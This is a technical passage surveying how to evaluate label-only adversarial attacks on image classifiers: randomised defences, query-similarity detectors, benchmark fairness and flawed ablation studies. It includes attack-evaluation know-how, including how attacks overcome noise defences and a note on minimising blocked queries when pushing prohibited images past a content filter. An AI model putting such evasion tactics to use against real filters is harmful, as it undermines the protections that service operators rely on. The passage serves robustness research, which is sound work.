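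HopSkipJumpAttack's final distances on noise-free MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers hardly changed over a wide range of radii, even though Chen and colleagues measured lower cosines at large radii, where curvature may cause errors. An evaluator who suspects noise can therefore increase the radius at little risk, at least on small images.

The larger radius and the noise-tolerant search probably matter more than the exact probe count. In an appendix, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJumpAttack's probe count by factors from 1 to 5 on a deterministic classifier. Progress per query stayed the same, as the flat model predicts. They conclude that their formulas for the probe count are not essential to the attack's success.

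### Do randomised defences make a model more robust?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested PopSkipJump against dropout (switching off random units of the network), Gaussian noise on the input, and random cropping and resizing. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump got about as close to the boundary as HopSkipJumpAttack did on the undefended model. They conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness. This conclusion concerns distance and applies to an attacker who can make the necessary queries. When the number of queries is fixed, the same defences can still stop most attacks.

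One defence Chen and colleagues tested on MNIST was region-based classification, which labels many random points around the input and returns the majority label. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 82% of images after 2,000 queries, at an l-infinity distance of 0.3, and with 10,000 to 50,000 queries it matched a white-box attack tailored to this defence. The binary search had become unstable, so they had to loosen its tolerance θ to 0.01, about 220 times the usual value for l2 attacks on MNIST. If the probe radius follows the tolerance through the formula δ = √d·θD, it becomes √d·D/100, the radius PopSkipJump later adopted. The looser tolerance may therefore have helped partly by enlarging the probes.

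More recent tests suggest that the apparent strength of a randomised defence depends on the query budget. In *BlackboxBench*, with a budget of 100,000 queries, random input noise mainly raised the number of queries per success and only slightly reduced the success rate. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* found that random noise on either the input or the network's internal features did improve robustness to label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. RayS beat the attacks that read scores, even on defended models. Neither test used an attack that models the noise, so both probably overstate the protection against an attacker who does.

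### Limits on access

A label-only attack sends many highly similar images, up to tens of thousands according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). Some services therefore compare each new query with recent ones and block users whose queries are too similar. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, a detector called Blacklight flagged HopSkipJumpAttack on every image after about nine queries, long before the attack could finish its first gradient estimate.

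Detectors and rate limits leave the classifier's decision boundary unchanged. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so an attack with 25,000 queries would take about 14 minutes. Because a good detector can make a fragile classifier look robust, an evaluator with access to the model should measure the classifier with these protections switched off and report the detector's performance separately.

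Chen and colleagues also suggest that a model could return "unknown" for inputs on which it has low confidence, but they didn't test this. The effect depends on how the evaluator counts that answer. If "unknown" counts as a failed attack, the boundary moves outwards and the plot should resemble that of adversarial training. The attack may also have trouble starting, because the model will probably label random noise "unknown". If "unknown" counts as a success, the boundary moves inwards and the model looks less robust.

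### Telling a robust model from a spoiled estimate

An estimate can go wrong even without a defence. In the 1,000-query comparison above, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 20.5% of images on the undefended ResNet-50, at an l-infinity limit of 0.05. With 5,000 queries it succeeded on only 21.0%, and half of those successes came within about 150 queries, around its first step. Yet Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on the same architecture and dataset, so more than half of their images were well inside the limit.

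Different images and weights are unlikely to account for such a gap. The attack seems to have stalled in the newer experiment, possibly because rounding erased its tiny probes. Its 10.5% on the adversarially trained ImageNet model is therefore weak evidence about that model. Running the same code on an undefended model and comparing the result with published figures would catch this kind of problem.

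**Repeated queries.** Submitting the final adversarial example 100 times shows whether its label varies and whether the attack succeeds more often than not. The evaluator should do the same at a few boundary points, where labels are noisiest. Identical labels don't fully rule out randomness, because a defence may derive its random numbers from the input and so treat the same image the same way every time. Checking for this requires reading the code.

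If the distance keeps falling when the attack is given ten times the queries, the original budget was too small to show robustness. If the distance stays flat, the result is harder to interpret. The attack may have reached a minimum, or its gradient estimates may carry no information, in which case more queries won't help.

The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient distinguishes these two cases. If the estimator is working, 200 probes should give a cosine close to the value calculated earlier, 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image or 0.029 for a 224 by 224 image. If the model's output probabilities are saturated, the evaluator should compute the true gradient from the raw scores that precede them, which gives the same direction at the boundary. If the model is randomised, the evaluator should average the true gradient over many random draws.

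Some models, such as the binarised random forest, have no useful gradient to compare with. The evaluator can then send fresh probes and count how often the estimate predicts their labels correctly, by checking whether each probe direction points with or against it. On a flat boundary, an estimate with cosine γ predicts a share

1/2 + arcsin(γ)/π

of the labels. At γ = 0.20 that is 56%, and 1,000 fresh probes are enough to distinguish it from the 50% of a useless estimate. At γ = 0.029 it is only 50.9%, and the test takes tens of thousands of probes.

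If a white-box attack finds adversarial examples much closer to the original inputs than a label-only attack does, the label-only attack failed and the model is less robust than it seemed. The white-box attack must suit the defence, for example by averaging gradients over the randomness, or it may fail too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a more specific test, which replaces every gradient estimate in PopSkipJump with the true gradient and changes nothing else. If only the true-gradient version gets close, the estimates are at fault. If both versions stall at a distance that white-box attacks easily beat, the problem lies elsewhere, most likely in the boundary search or the starting point. On 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary attack ended at distances similar to those of the true-gradient version and two standard white-box attacks, even at high noise.

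## Setting up a fair comparison between attacks

How attacks rank depends on choices the evaluator makes before running them. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) gives an example from score-based attacks. On an Inception-v3 network, one paper reported 92.2% success for Square Attack and another reported 100% for ZO-ADMM. The Square Attack figure counts only adversarial examples within a fixed distance of the original, while the ZO-ADMM figure counts any misclassified image, however far away. By the ZO-ADMM standard, every label-only attack that finds a starting point would score 100%.

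### Images

All attacks should run on the same images, and the model should classify each of them correctly, because an attack doesn't need to change an image the model already gets wrong. The choice of images matters most when the comparison also covers different models. In *BlackboxBench*, a normally trained ResNet-50 classifies 76% of ImageNet validation images correctly and an adversarially trained one 55%. If model errors counted as successful attacks, attacks on the adversarially trained model would start with a 45% success rate. If each model were tested only on the images it classifies correctly, the adversarially trained model would probably get an easier set, which would make the defence look stronger. Suya and colleagues avoid both problems by using 100 images that all their attacked models classify correctly.

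*BlackboxBench* uses 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and repeats the test on five such random sets. Success rates and query counts varied little between sets, and the ranking of attacks stayed the same. Results for individual images varied widely, so a much smaller sample could easily produce a different ranking. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 5 points with 100.

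When two attacks run on the same images, only the images where one succeeds and the other fails help to rank them. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, the paper's attack, DPAttack, succeeded on 195 of 200 images after 1,000 queries, and a rival, ADBA, succeeded on 187. If ADBA never succeeded where DPAttack failed, the split is 8 to 0 in DPAttack's favor, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. If ADBA succeeded on all five of DPAttack's failures, the split is 13 to 5, which chance would produce about 10% of the time. Finding out which is true would take a list of results per image, because the published rates fit both cases.

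Some images are also too easy to be informative. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of their images with its first query, which adds random noise without feedback from the model. They recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, smaller perturbation limits and adversarially trained models.

### Starting points

The starting point alone can determine which attack does better in a comparison. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* ran ADBA's search on a vision transformer from several starting directions, with 500 queries each. The search succeeded on 52.5% of images when it started from Gaussian noise and on 76.5% when it started from another image. To compare search methods, an evaluator should therefore give every attack the same starting point. If a paper proposes a new starting point, the older attacks should also be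 run from it.

Targeted attacks also need a rule for choosing the target class. *BlackboxBench* targets the class with the median score for each image, which is neither the easiest nor the hardest. If an attack can't start on an image, that image should count as a failure. *BlackboxBench*'s plot of queries per image leaves these failures out, which could make an attack that often can't start look better than it is.

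### Distances

An evaluator can measure every attack in both norms, but the two limits may allow changes of very different sizes. *BlackboxBench* uses an l2 limit of 3 and an l-infinity limit of 0.03. On a 224 by 224 image, a change of 0.03 to every value has an l2 length of 11.6, almost four times the l2 limit. A success rate under one of these limits is therefore a poor guide to the rate under the other.

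A common l2 threshold for ImageNet is √(0.001·d), which is about 12.3 for d = 150,528. This equals the mean squared error of 0.001 used in the tests of QEBA and DBA-GP, and it allows a root-mean-square change of 0.032, or 8 brightness steps per value. Any change within an l-infinity limit of 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 12.2, so it also passes this threshold. The reverse doesn't hold, because an l2 attack can concentrate its change in a few values. The formula gives 1.75 for a CIFAR-10 image and 16.4 for the 299 by 299 images that Inception-v3 takes, so the threshold should always appear with the image size.

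This threshold is loose for untargeted attacks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance was below it after 1,000 queries. For targeted attacks, the median was still far above it after 5,000 queries, so the threshold distinguishes between targeted attacks over a much wider range of query budgets.

### What counts as a query

Every input submitted to the attacked model should count, including those used to find a starting point, repeat an earlier query or test a step size. Queries used for tuning are easier to overlook. DPAttack can choose one of its settings separately for each image, which takes about 15 queries on a normally trained model and 25 on an adversarially trained one. For tiny query budgets, its paper suggests choosing the setting beforehand on a few images. The per-image count then leaves out those queries, so they should be reported separately. The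 same applies to PSBA, whose search for the best number of dimensions takes at least 10,000 queries for each scale it tries.

Attacks differ in computing time as well as in the number of queries they need. Suya and colleagues compared RayS, a simple search, with an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of where adversarial examples lie. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often with few queries, but RayS did much better for a given running time. An evaluator running the model on a local machine may care more about time than queries, unlike an attacker who pays for each query.

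Some queries may also be riskier for the attacker than others. When someone tries to get a prohibited picture past a content filter, each blocked query may lead to a warning or a closed account, while a query that passes draws no attention. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr have therefore argued that counting both kinds equally is misleading for security systems. The filter would block about half of an attack's probes near the decision boundary, so HopSkipJumpAttack would trigger it hundreds of times in its first thousand queries.

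Changing the search method can reduce the number of blocked queries. To locate the boundary among 64 equal steps, binary search takes 6 queries, of which about 3 are blocked on average. Moving toward the boundary one step at a time from the side that passes takes about 32 queries on average, but only the last is blocked. The slower search is preferable if a blocked query counts as more than about 14 ordinary ones. Evaluators can log the label of every query and report how many were blocked and how many passed, so that attacks can be compared under either weighting.

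### Budgets and summary figures

The table compares two imaginary attacks on five images by the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far. Attack A makes quick progress and then slows down, while attack B starts slowly and later does very well on some images.

| Image | A, 1,000 queries | B, 1,000 queries | A, 10,000 queries | B, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
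| 2 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 7 | 15 |
| **Median** | 9 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| **Mean** | 10.6 | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| **Success at threshold 4** | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| **Success at threshold 8** | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

After 1,000 queries, A is ahead on all four measures. After 10,000, B is ahead on the median and at the stricter threshold, while A is still ahead on the mean and at the looser threshold. An author could therefore make either attack look better by choosing which budget and measure to report.

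Real attacks can also change rank as the number of queries grows. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, HopSkipJumpAttack had a higher success rate than TtBA after 200 queries (17.5% against 10.5%) but a much lower one after 5,000 (21.0% against 67.5%).

The median distance is the threshold at which an attack succeeds on half the images. It doesn't show the spread of distances or how the attack does on its worst images. The mean includes those images, but one or two failures can dominate it. Mahmood and Rathbun object instead that a median distance doesn't show how many attacks succeed. That objection doesn't quite fit a label-only attack that minimises distance, since every point it returns is misclassified.

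The area under the curve of distance against queries summarises a whole run in one number. It favours attacks that get close early, and it depends on whether distance is plotted on a linear or logarithmic scale. In Ma and colleagues' results on a vision transformer, HopSkipJumpAttack had the smaller distance at 1,000 queries and Sign-OPT did at 10,000. Joining their published points with straight lines gives HopSkipJumpAttack the lower average distance over that range, 12.0 against 13.6 for Sign-OPT. With distance on a logarithmic scale, the two areas are practically equal.

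Average query counts can mislead even more, because most papers, and *BlackboxBench*, average only over successful attacks. In the DPAttack experiment, with a limit of 1,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack averaged 164 queries and ADBA averaged 163. But HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 20.5% of images and ADBA on 93.5%. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the averages become 829 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 217 for ADBA.

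The simplest remedy is to run each attack once to the largest budget, record the closest adversarial example found so far after every query, and publish success rates for several thresholds and budgets. This also keeps success rates from falling as the budget rises, as they do in several published tables. GeoDA, however, needs a separate run for each budget because it divides the budget between rounds in advance. Unless the evaluator turns off their stopping rule, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack may stop as soon as they get within the distance limit, so their final distances aren't comparable with those of an attack that continues.

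### Matched knowledge

An attack that has surrogate models may beat one that doesn't just because it has more information. Suya and colleagues tested this on a published claim about attacks that receive every class's score. ODS-RGF uses surrogate models' gradients to choose the directions in which it probes the target, and its paper reported that it beat Square Attack, which has no surrogates.

Suya and colleagues kept that paper's experimental setup and gave Square Attack the same four surrogates, in the simplest way they could. They first created adversarial examples for the surrogates and tried them on the target. Then they ran Square Attack only on the images where those examples had failed. They call this combination Hybrid-Square.

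| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as plain Square Attack, but ten times as many as Square Attack with surrogates. The original comparison therefore showed that surrogates help, not that ODS-RGF makes good use of them.

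The averages also suggest why the hybrid does so well. If the images left for Square Attack were of ordinary difficulty, an average of 117 would mean that about 5% of images were left. They were probably harder, so the share may have been even smaller. In that case, examples made on the surrogates succeeded on nearly all the images, and the choice of search method hardly mattered.

The experiment used scores, but a label-only attacker can use the same baseline, since checking whether a transferred example works takes just one label. A paper that proposes a label-only attack with surrogates should include this baseline. In the studies of SQBA and Prior-OPT, starting from a surrogate already produced large gains at small query budgets, so a comparison with ordinary HopSkipJumpAttack or Sign-OPT can't show how much of the gain comes from the surrogate and how much from the new method.

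A fair comparison also includes attacks that use less information from the model, because an attack that uses more has shown little until it beats the best of them. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks in which the model returns only the top class and its score. Their version clearly beat the previous best attack for that setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly beat both.

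### BlackboxBench's ranking

*BlackboxBench* is the broadest attempt at a common test. It runs 13 label-only attacks through shared code on 14 models, six for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Five of the 14 were adversarially trained. The four settings combine untargeted and targeted attacks with the two norms. Untargeted attacks get 10,000 queries and targeted ones get 100,000. In total there are 630 evaluations, each of one attack on one model in one setting.

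On an undefended ResNet-50, CISA had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries in all four settings. RayS was the best of the attacks that the benchmark classes as random search. In a plot of distance against queries for untargeted l-infinity attacks, CISA's distance fell fastest at first. The distances for RayS and SFA also fell quickly, while those for OPT and Sign-OPT remained large even after many queries.

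CISA has a large and consistent lead, but we can't tell from it which search method is best, because CISA uses a surrogate model to choose its starting point and guide its sampling. RayS and Sign-OPT don't use one. PSBA and NonLinear-BA are in between, since they learn their probe directions from surrogate gradients. A fairer comparison would rank the attacks separately for each level of attacker knowledge.

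The benchmark also runs most attacks in both norms, even those designed for only one, so a low rank may reflect a poor adaptation to the other norm. It also groups attacks loosely into its two categories. It lists GeoDA under random search, although GeoDA estimates the boundary normal, and Triangle Attack under gradient estimation, although it estimates no gradient. Category averages are therefore less reliable than results for individual attacks.

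### Attacks that estimate no gradient

Comparing only gradient-estimating attacks can show which estimator is best, but not whether estimating a gradient is worth the queries it uses. Testing that requires including attacks that work without using queries to estimate a gradient, and several exist.

**SurFree** draws a random direction, usually a smooth one, and searches for a closer adversarial example along an arc in the plane spanned by that direction and the current one. CGBA constructs its semicircle the same way, but uses an estimated normal instead of a random direction. Mahmood and Rathbun list a 90% success rate for SurFree with 500 queries on a ResNet-18.

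SurFree shouldn't be efficient on a flat boundary, because each search along a random direction takes more than 1.6 queries. OPT's finite differences are inefficient for the same reason. SurFree's early progress presumably comes from its smooth directions and from boundaries that aren't flat.

**Triangle Attack** considers the triangle formed by the original image, the current adversarial example and a candidate. If β is the angle at the original image and α the angle at the candidate, the law of sines gives

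new distance = current distance · sin(α + β) / sin α.

With α = 90° and β = 20°, the candidate is 6% closer than the current point. With α = 100°, it is 12% closer but less likely to fool the classifier. The attack raises α after a success and lowers it after a failure. It does not need a point exactly on the boundary.

**RayS** was designed for the l-infinity norm and searches only sign directions, starting with the one that increases every value. It reverses the first half of the values, keeps the change if the boundary is nearer, and does the same with the second half. It then repeats this with quarters, eighths and so on. Mahmood and Rathbun list a success rate of 98.9% on Inception-v3, with an average of 748 queries.

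**ADBA**, proposed by Wang, Zuo and colleagues in 2025, keeps this scheme but avoids most of the binary searches. Finding a boundary distance to within 0.001 takes about ten queries, yet the attack only needs to determine which of two directions is better. ADBA therefore tests both directions at the same distance. If one succeeds and the other fails, the comparison ends. If both succeed, the attack tries a smaller distance, and if both fail, a larger one. Wang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the two directions are independent. If each also has an even chance of success at the distance tested, the results differ half the time, so a comparison takes two attempts, or four queries, on average.

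DPAttack, from January 2026, improves the starting direction and the choice of blocks. Its starting direction consists of the signs of a random pattern whose mix of frequencies matches that of the original image. On a ResNet-50, such directions reached the boundary at a mean l-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. DPAttack then flips whole patches of equal sign instead of cutting across them, which reduces the number of units to search from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000.

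These are success rates for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with an l-infinity limit of 0.05, on 200 ImageNet images:

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | TtBA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 10.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 19.0% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 32.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
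| 5,000 | 21.0% | 67.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The DPAttack column shows results for the version that chooses its block size during the attack. The paper also reports a version with a fixed block size, but that size was selected in hindsight because it had the best average success across budgets, which makes the comparison less fair.

All three sign-based attacks reach 100% success within 5,000 queries and differ only in how many queries they need. The median is 263 for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack.

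### Which approach suits which objective

Suya and colleagues favour gradient estimation for minimising the change and gradient-free search for a fixed limit, especially in l-infinity. The table supports their preference for gradient-free search under a fixed limit. HopSkipJumpAttack's results there are suspiciously poor, as the previous section explained, but TtBA kept improving and was still well behind. On a larger CLIP model, TtBA reached 89.5% after 30,000 queries, compared with 96.5% for RayS and 99.0% for ADBA. *BlackboxBench* also found that random search did clearly better in untargeted l-infinity attacks.

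Geometry explains part of this. Suppose the boundary is flat and the entries of its normal vector follow a Gaussian distribution. The best l2 perturbation changes some values far more than others, so on a 224 by 224 image its largest change is about 3.7 times the smallest l-infinity norm that reaches the boundary. The best sign direction reaches the boundary with an l2 norm only about 1.25 times the minimum. Restricting the search to sign directions is therefore ideal for l-infinity and only slightly worse for l2.

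That makes the first half of the claim less certain. The DPAttack paper reports that its attack also beat SurFree, Tangent Attack and CGBA under l2 limits, which would not be expected from the survey's division. A floor 25% above the shortest distance hardly matters when the limit is generous or the budget is small. It should matter once an attack gets close to the minimum, and gradient estimation should do better there. The survey's claim also combines two distinctions, one between a fixed limit and a minimum distance, and the other between l-infinity and l2. Testing both kinds of attack in both norms, at many thresholds and budgets, would show which distinction is responsible.

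### Do sign-flipping searches estimate a gradient?

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* argues that RayS and its successors approximate the sign of the gradient without computing it. If so, the two families are less distinct than their names suggest.

When ADBA tests a reversed block at the current distance, the result shows whether the ray distance g has fallen, which is exactly what a Sign-OPT probe measures. Reversing a single value on a 224 by 224 image turns the ray by about 0.3 degrees, as much as one of Sign-OPT's probes. Sign-OPT collects 200 of these results before it moves, while a sign-flipping search acts on each success immediately. However, the early reversals are far too large to measure a local slope, because reversing half the values turns the ray by 90 degrees.

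The paper's Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the cosine between the final direction of RayS and the sign of the true gradient:

cosine ≥ (average size of a gradient entry / largest possible size) · (1 − total error).

For entries that follow a bell curve, the first factor is at most about 0.17 on a 224 by 224 image, so the theorem guarantees only a modest resemblance even if the search makes no mistakes. The error term could also be large. The theorem measures a block's influence by adding up the absolute values of its gradient entries, but reversing a block changes the score by a signed sum, in which entries of opposite sign cancel. The paper describes this cancellation, and DPAttack's patches are designed to reduce it. The bound guarantees nothing if the total error exceeds 1, and the theorem does not rule that out.

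The measurements are more persuasive. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, the cosine rose as RayS, ADBA and DPAttack used more queries, and it rose fastest for DPAttack. The paper computes the gradient at the original image, as does FGSM, a white-box attack that takes a single step along the gradient's sign. HopSkipJumpAttack instead estimates the normal at the boundary, which can differ considerably from that gradient when the boundary is far away or curved. A sign-flipping search can also find a better direction than FGSM's, because it keeps any change that brings the boundary closer, even if the change doesn't match the gradient.

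## Reading ablation studies when attacks are compared on defended models

An ablation study removes or changes one component of a method to see what that component contributes. Most papers that propose a label-only attack include one, and readers rely on it to decide which idea made the attack better. Often it can't support that decision, because several things changed at once or because the plotted numbers don't come from an attack at all. It helps to ask six questions, in this order:

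1. What changed? A new version of an attack often has a new step-size rule as well as the component in its name.
2. What stayed the same? The images, starting points, surrogate models and query limit should all match.
3. What did the study measure? A cosine describes one gradient estimate, and a convergence bound describes a worst case under certain assumptions. Only a distance or a success rate describes the whole attack.
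4. Which model did the attack run on?
5. How many queries had the attack used?
6. How much would the numbers vary with another run or other images?

Ma and colleagues ran a check that shows how much a mismatch in starting points can distort a comparison. They gave four attacks the same surrogate, ConViT, and ran each one twice against a vision transformer. In one run the attack used its own starting point, and in the other it started from a PGD attack on the surrogate. These are the mean l2 distances after 1,000 queries:

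| Attack | Own starting point | PGD starting point |
|---|---|---|
| SQBA | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 22.7 | 11.2 |
| Prior-OPT | 26.6 | 8.7 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 46.9 | 9.0 |

When each attack uses its own starting points, the worst distance is 3.6 times the best, and SQBA ranks first. With PGD starting points, the worst is only 1.3 times the best, and SQBA ranks third. Someone who saw only the middle column might attribute Prior-OPT's poor result to its gradient estimator, when it was mostly due to a poor starting point.

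The choice of model to attack matters about as much. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) criticises earlier label-only attacks for performing inconsistently across networks or taking too long to run. In Xu and colleagues' results, for example, GeoDA's mean distance after 10,000 queries was 10% larger than Sign-OPT's on Inception-v4 but 93% larger on Swin Transformer.

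### Plotted formulas and real attacks

Only one of the four panels in the Prior-OPT ablation figure comes from running an attack. The other three plot Ma and colleagues' own formulas for the expected cosine, with d = 3,072. One varies the accuracy α of a single prior, another the number of directions q, and the third the number of priors. A second figure does the same for the mean squared cosine.

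Such plots make it easy to see what a theorem implies, for example how Prior-Sign-OPT gets worse as its prior approaches perfection. But they are not evidence that the theorem describes real attacks, because the curves are computed from the theorem and not from attack results.

The curves also depend on chosen parameter values. In the panel that varies q, Prior-Sign-OPT falls below Sign-OPT at about 500 directions. According to the formula, the curves cross there only if α is about 0.26. They would cross at about 1,230 directions if α were 0.1, and at about 205 if α were 0.6. For a 224 by 224 image with α = 0.26, the crossing moves to about 3,600 directions, so the crossing shown in the panel is irrelevant to ImageNet attacks that use 200 directions.

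Ma and colleagues write that the panel with several priors "validates" the benefit of adding more. The panel is computed from a formula, so the evidence for that benefit has to come from their attacks. Against a ResNet-101, Prior-OPT's mean distances after 10,000 queries were 2.16, 1.98, 1.65, 1.60 and 1.61 with one to five surrogates. Each added surrogate reduced the distance until the fifth, which brought no further improvement.

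The one panel with real attacks shows Prior-OPT on Swin Transformer at several values of q. A smaller q gave smaller distances early on and larger ones later. In the formula for the cosine, a larger q always gives a higher value. The two results are compatible because a smaller q makes each estimate worse but allows more steps from the same number of queries. An evaluator therefore can't choose q from a plot of cosines.

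CIFAR-10 allows a more direct test because its images have 3,072 values, the number used in the plots. The formulas give Prior-OPT the higher cosine, but Prior-Sign-OPT did better in the actual attacks.

The ablation figure for PARS-OPT plots the convergence bound in one panel and the coefficient ζ in the other three, again with d = 3,072, and includes no attack results. Xu and colleagues describe settings that raise ζ as improving performance because a larger ζ lowers the bound. But the bound assumes that the ray distance is convex, which isn't true in any real attack, as the section on convergence explained. Even if it were, a lower upper bound wouldn't imply a smaller distance.

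The plots are also misleading about query use, because ζ and the bound are based on rounds instead of queries. In the panel where ζ rises with q, doubling q roughly doubles √ζ, which halves the number of rounds needed for a given bound. But each round then uses about twice as many probes, so the gain almost disappears at a fixed query budget.

The same problem affects the comparison with and without a prior. Xu and colleagues conclude that an effective prior lowers the bound even if it captures only a small share of the gradient. If the prior captures 1% of the squared gradient and q is 200, it reduces the number of rounds by about 10%, according to the formula for ζ. But measuring and using the prior takes about three more binary searches per round. At 15 queries per search, this increases the queries per round from 230 to 274, or by 19%. So although the prior lowers the bound for a given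 number of rounds, it raises the bound for a given number of queries.

Measuring the cosine between the estimated and true gradients gives better evidence than a formula, because the measurement can contradict the theory. Chen and colleagues made this comparison on a trained network when they tested HopSkipJumpAttack's probe radius and baseline. Neither ablation figure includes such a measurement, though it would have been easy to add, because the experimenters had the attacked models and could have recorded α at every step.

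### An ablation rebuilt from a results table

The main results table of Xu and colleagues contains a better ablation than their figure. It covers attacks with different combinations of three components: momentum, a surrogate prior, and a 9,408-dimensional subspace for the random directions. The surrogate is Inception-ResNet-v2 when the target is Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 when the target is Swin Transformer. Rearranging the rows by component gives the following mean l2 distances for untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries.

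| Attack | Momentum | One prior | Subspace | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | no | no | no | 8.79 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | yes | no | no | 9.30 | 7.21 |
| Prior-OPT | no | yes | no | 4.03 | 9.63 |
| PARS-OPT | yes | yes | no | 3.82 | 5.01 |
| ARS-OPT-S | yes | no | yes | 3.92 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT-S | yes | yes | yes | 3.54 | 4.31 |
| (not tested) | no | no | yes | – | – |
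| (not tested) | no | yes | yes | – | – |

It would be natural to ask how much a prior contributes, but the table gives six different answers:

| Components already present | Effect of a prior, Inception-v4 | Effect of a prior, Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| none | −54% | −3% |
| momentum | −59% | −31% |
| momentum and subspace | −10% | +8% |

On Swin Transformer, the same ResNet-50 prior has almost no effect on the attack when used alone, helps a lot when combined with momentum, and makes the attack slightly worse once the random directions come from a subspace.

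Part of the reason is probably that a prior and a subspace both direct the search towards places where the gradient is likely to lie, so an attack that has one gains less from the other. A good subspace also makes each random probe more informative, so the attack gives up more information when it uses queries for the prior's binary searches instead.

The subspace shows the same pattern. Adding it to ARS-OPT cuts the distance by 58% on Inception-v4 and 45% on Swin Transformer. Adding it to PARS-OPT with two priors increases the distance from 3.05 to 3.45 on Inception-v4 and from 3.23 to 3.85 on Swin Transformer. This gap appears early in the attack. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, the distance was already 20.5 with the subspace and 9.9 without it. A subspace limits how small the distance can get, but that limit matters late in an attack, so it can't be the main cause. A step size that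 suits one version better than the other could produce the gap, but the table doesn't provide enough information to confirm that.

#### The missing comparison

Xu and colleagues never tested Sign-OPT with a subspace but without momentum. This matters because ARS-OPT-S, one of their best attacks, uses both. They attribute its success in targeted attacks to the lookahead direction that momentum provides.

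For untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, however, nothing in the table suggests that momentum helped. Momentum alone increased the distance from 8.79 to 9.30, and adding the subspace then reduced it to 3.92. QEBA, which adds a subspace to HopSkipJumpAttack and has no momentum, did slightly better at 3.66, compared with 11.65 for HopSkipJumpAttack. A subspace is therefore enough to get this close without momentum.

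On Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT-S reached 3.99, better than QEBA's 7.02. Both attacks use a subspace, so the subspace can't explain the whole result. Momentum is a good candidate for the rest, since ARS-OPT also beat Sign-OPT on this model without a subspace.

We can guess the missing distances in two ways. If the subspace cut Sign-OPT's distance by the same percentage as it cut ARS-OPT's, Sign-OPT would reach 3.7 on Inception-v4 and 5.5 on Swin Transformer. If it helped Sign-OPT as much as it helped HopSkipJumpAttack, the distances would be 2.8 and 6.5. Under either guess, momentum slightly hurts the subspace attack on Inception-v4 and helps it on Swin Transformer. I wouldn't put much weight on either guess, because the effect of a prior varied so much with the other components. Running the experiment would only require changing where Sign-OPT draws its random directions.

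ARS-OPT differs from Sign-OPT in more than momentum, because it also uses a fixed step size and a measured slope. A cleaner test would keep both of those changes and set the lookahead weight to zero, so that the attack makes each gradient estimate at the current direction. Any remaining difference from ARS-OPT would then come from momentum.

#### Models, budgets and chance

The two columns differ in both the network's architecture and how much the subspace reduces the dimension. Inception-v4 takes 299 by 299 images, so the subspace has about 1/29 of the full dimension, compared with 1/16 for Swin Transformer. The larger reduction could partly explain why the subspace helped more on Inception-v4, regardless of the shape of the network's decision boundary.

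The query budget and the type of attack also change the result. On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (46.6 against 48.2) but behind from 4,000 onwards. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, it was well ahead (12.7 against 16.3). Results from this one network could therefore support a claim that momentum helps, hurts or makes little difference, depending on the budget and attack type chosen.

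The table has no error bars, so small differences are hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues list Prior-OPT with two surrogates on Inception-v4 twice, at 3.119 and 3.167. If these are separate runs, a difference of about 0.05 can arise by chance. PARS-OPT leads Prior-OPT by only 0.07 in the same setting, so I wouldn't treat that as an improvement. But one repeated value is a very rough guide to the variation between runs, and it doesn't show how much the results would change with other images.

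Adding a prior to ARS-OPT-S on Swin Transformer makes the mean distance 8% worse, a difference of 0.32. With 1,000 images, this would be two standard errors if the differences for individual images had a standard deviation of 5. That standard deviation can't be calculated from the published means, but anyone with the distances for each image could calculate it in a few lines of code.

### What the tests on defended models mix together

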